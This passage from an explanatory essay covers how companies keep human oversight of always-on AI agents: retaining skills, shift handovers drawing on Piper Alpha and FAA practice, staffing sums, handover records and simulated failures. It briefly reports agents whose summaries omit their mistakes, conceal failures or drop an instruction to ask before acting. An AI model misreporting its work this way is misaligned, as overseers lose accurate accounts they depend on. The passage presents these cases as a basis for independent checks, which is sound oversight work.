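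An experiment could test whether the skills people gain by supervising agents replace the skills they used to do the work themselves. A company would plant familiar faults, unfamiliar faults and omissions in a set of agent logs. It would give the same logs to people who had only supervised agents and to people who still did part of the work by hand, then switch the agent off and ask both groups to finish the job. The new skills would have replaced the old ones if the supervisors caught as many unfamiliar faults as the other group, raised no more false alarms and recovered as quickly.

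### When responsibility changes hands

Even an overseer with all the right skills needs to know what the agent is currently doing. An always-on agent keeps working when one overseer takes over from another, and important information can be lost at each handover.

Process plants treat shift handover as a separate task. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises operators to hand over face to face, with written notes, and to make both people responsible for communicating clearly. It recommends more care during maintenance or abnormal operation, and when someone returns from a long absence.

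When one American air traffic controller relieves another, they follow an FAA procedure. The incoming controller first looks over the position and its traffic, then receives a briefing based on a checklist and asks questions. The two make clear when responsibility passes. The outgoing controller then checks that the briefing left nothing out and may stay to help.

The 1988 disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, shows what can happen when an incoming shift lacks one fact. On 6 July, day-shift workers removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. That night the other pump stopped, and the night shift tried to restart the first one, unaware that its valve was missing. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the leak most probably came from the plate. He criticised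 the handover and the work permit system that should have warned the night shift.

An overseer could make a similar mistake with an agent's permissions. Suppose the day overseer suspends orders to one supplier because its bank details have changed suspiciously. At midnight the agent reports that it can't order an urgent part. The night overseer assumes the missing permission is a configuration error and restores it. The restriction needed a note saying why it was imposed, who imposed it and what had to happen before anyone lifted it.

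### How many people one agent needs

A week has 168 hours. If each overseer works about 35 of them, covering the week takes 168 ÷ 35 = 4.8 people, so at least five before anyone takes leave.

Handovers add to this. With eight-hour shifts, there are 21 a week. If each incoming person overlaps with the last for 15 minutes, the weekly total rises to 173.25 hours, which five people can just cover. With a half-hour overlap, the upper end of Bainbridge's range for plant operators, the total is 178.5 hours, and the company needs a sixth person or some overtime. If each person also has eight weeks a year of leave, training and sickness, the company needs about six full-time staff on average, even with the shorter overlap.

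That pays for one person on duty at a time. If the agents must be watched continuously and two people alternate to stay alert, the company needs about ten people, not counting cover for leave. A large company could spread the cost by having one team oversee many agents, but each handover would then have to cover every agent.

The factory won't hire five people to watch a mailbox, but it can restrict what the agent may do outside office hours. The manager still has to take over oversight on Monday morning, after the agent has run unattended for 63 hours, with no colleague to ask about what it did.

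### What the next overseer needs to know

A complete log isn't a handover, because the new overseer would have to reconstruct the current situation from hundreds of past events. He or she needs a short record of what is still in force:

| Part of the record | Example from the mailbox | Where to check it without asking the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Open commitments | The agent promised a supplier payment by Thursday | Sent mail and the order system |
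| Changed goals | On Tuesday the manager put cost ahead of speed | The manager's own dated instructions |
| Permissions in force | Orders to one supplier are suspended until the bank confirms its details | The settings of the mailbox and purchasing system |
| Pending actions | Forty emails will go out at nine | The mail queue and the scheduler |

A change of goal is easy to lose track of because the old goal may still be in the agent's memory. If the record shows only the latest instruction, the new overseer can't tell, for example, that half of the open orders were placed when speed was the priority. The record also needs to show when each pending action will happen, since the new overseer may have only minutes to stop one.

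### Summaries written by the agent

The quickest way to produce this record is to ask the agent for a summary. In the price-list example, it might write, "Cancelled fourteen orders after a sharp price rise." This would give the agent's action and its reason but not the mistake, because the agent is still treating the prices as per part. A manager who reads the summary first will probably start looking for a cheaper supplier.

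A summary can also leave out whatever the agent has forgotten. Summer Yue said that her agent lost the instruction to ask before acting. If such an agent listed its current instructions, the lost one wouldn't appear, and a new overseer would have no reason to suspect it had ever existed.

Because agents' reports can also conceal failures, Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries against raw action logs to find where the two diverge.

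Checking a few entries at random shows whether summaries are generally reliable. A sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one error if 5% of entries are wrong, but less than a 7% chance if only one in 300 is wrong. For commitments and payments, software should therefore compare every item in the sent mail and order system with the summary and list anything the summary omits.

It is safer for ordinary software to compile the facts and for the agent to add its reasons underneath. The manager would see fourteen cancellations, with the old and new prices side by side, before reading the agent's explanation. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the underlying records.

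### Practice, simulated failures and independent logs

Independent logs help an overseer catch up on the current state of the work, but they don't preserve the judgement needed to interpret them. Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so making the overseer keep the log by hand adds little.

Overseers keep more of their skill when they regularly do the work by hand. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the plant themselves for a short period each shift, and the World Economic Forum article recommends that organisations require regular work without AI. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 57 pilots and found that practice and training had a significant effect on how well they flew by hand.

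If the factory has 20 suppliers with similar amounts of work, the manager could handle a different one each week instead of the agent. That is about 5% of the work, and the manager would get to every supplier in about five months. The manager should do the parts that involve thinking, such as comparing quotes and deciding what to order, but can let the agent type the emails. But ordinary weeks contain few emergencies, so this does little to prepare the manager for one.

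Simulated failures fill that gap. The factory could give the manager a copy of an old mailbox in which an agent has misread a delivery date, and ask what happened and what to do. Bainbridge argues that a simple simulator is enough to teach basic behaviour, but that training for faults that develop over time requires one that changes as the trainee watches. No simulator can include faults that nobody has imagined, so exercises should teach people how to investigate rather than repeat one failure until everyone knows the answer. In Bainbridge's view, making the real agent fail more often would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it.

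This takes time that the agent was supposed to save. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the most spending on training. The factory could find out how much training it needs by switching the agent off for one planned day every few months. A manager who can't find out what the agent has promised needs better records, and one who has the records but can't tell which promises are unwise needs more practice at purchasing.
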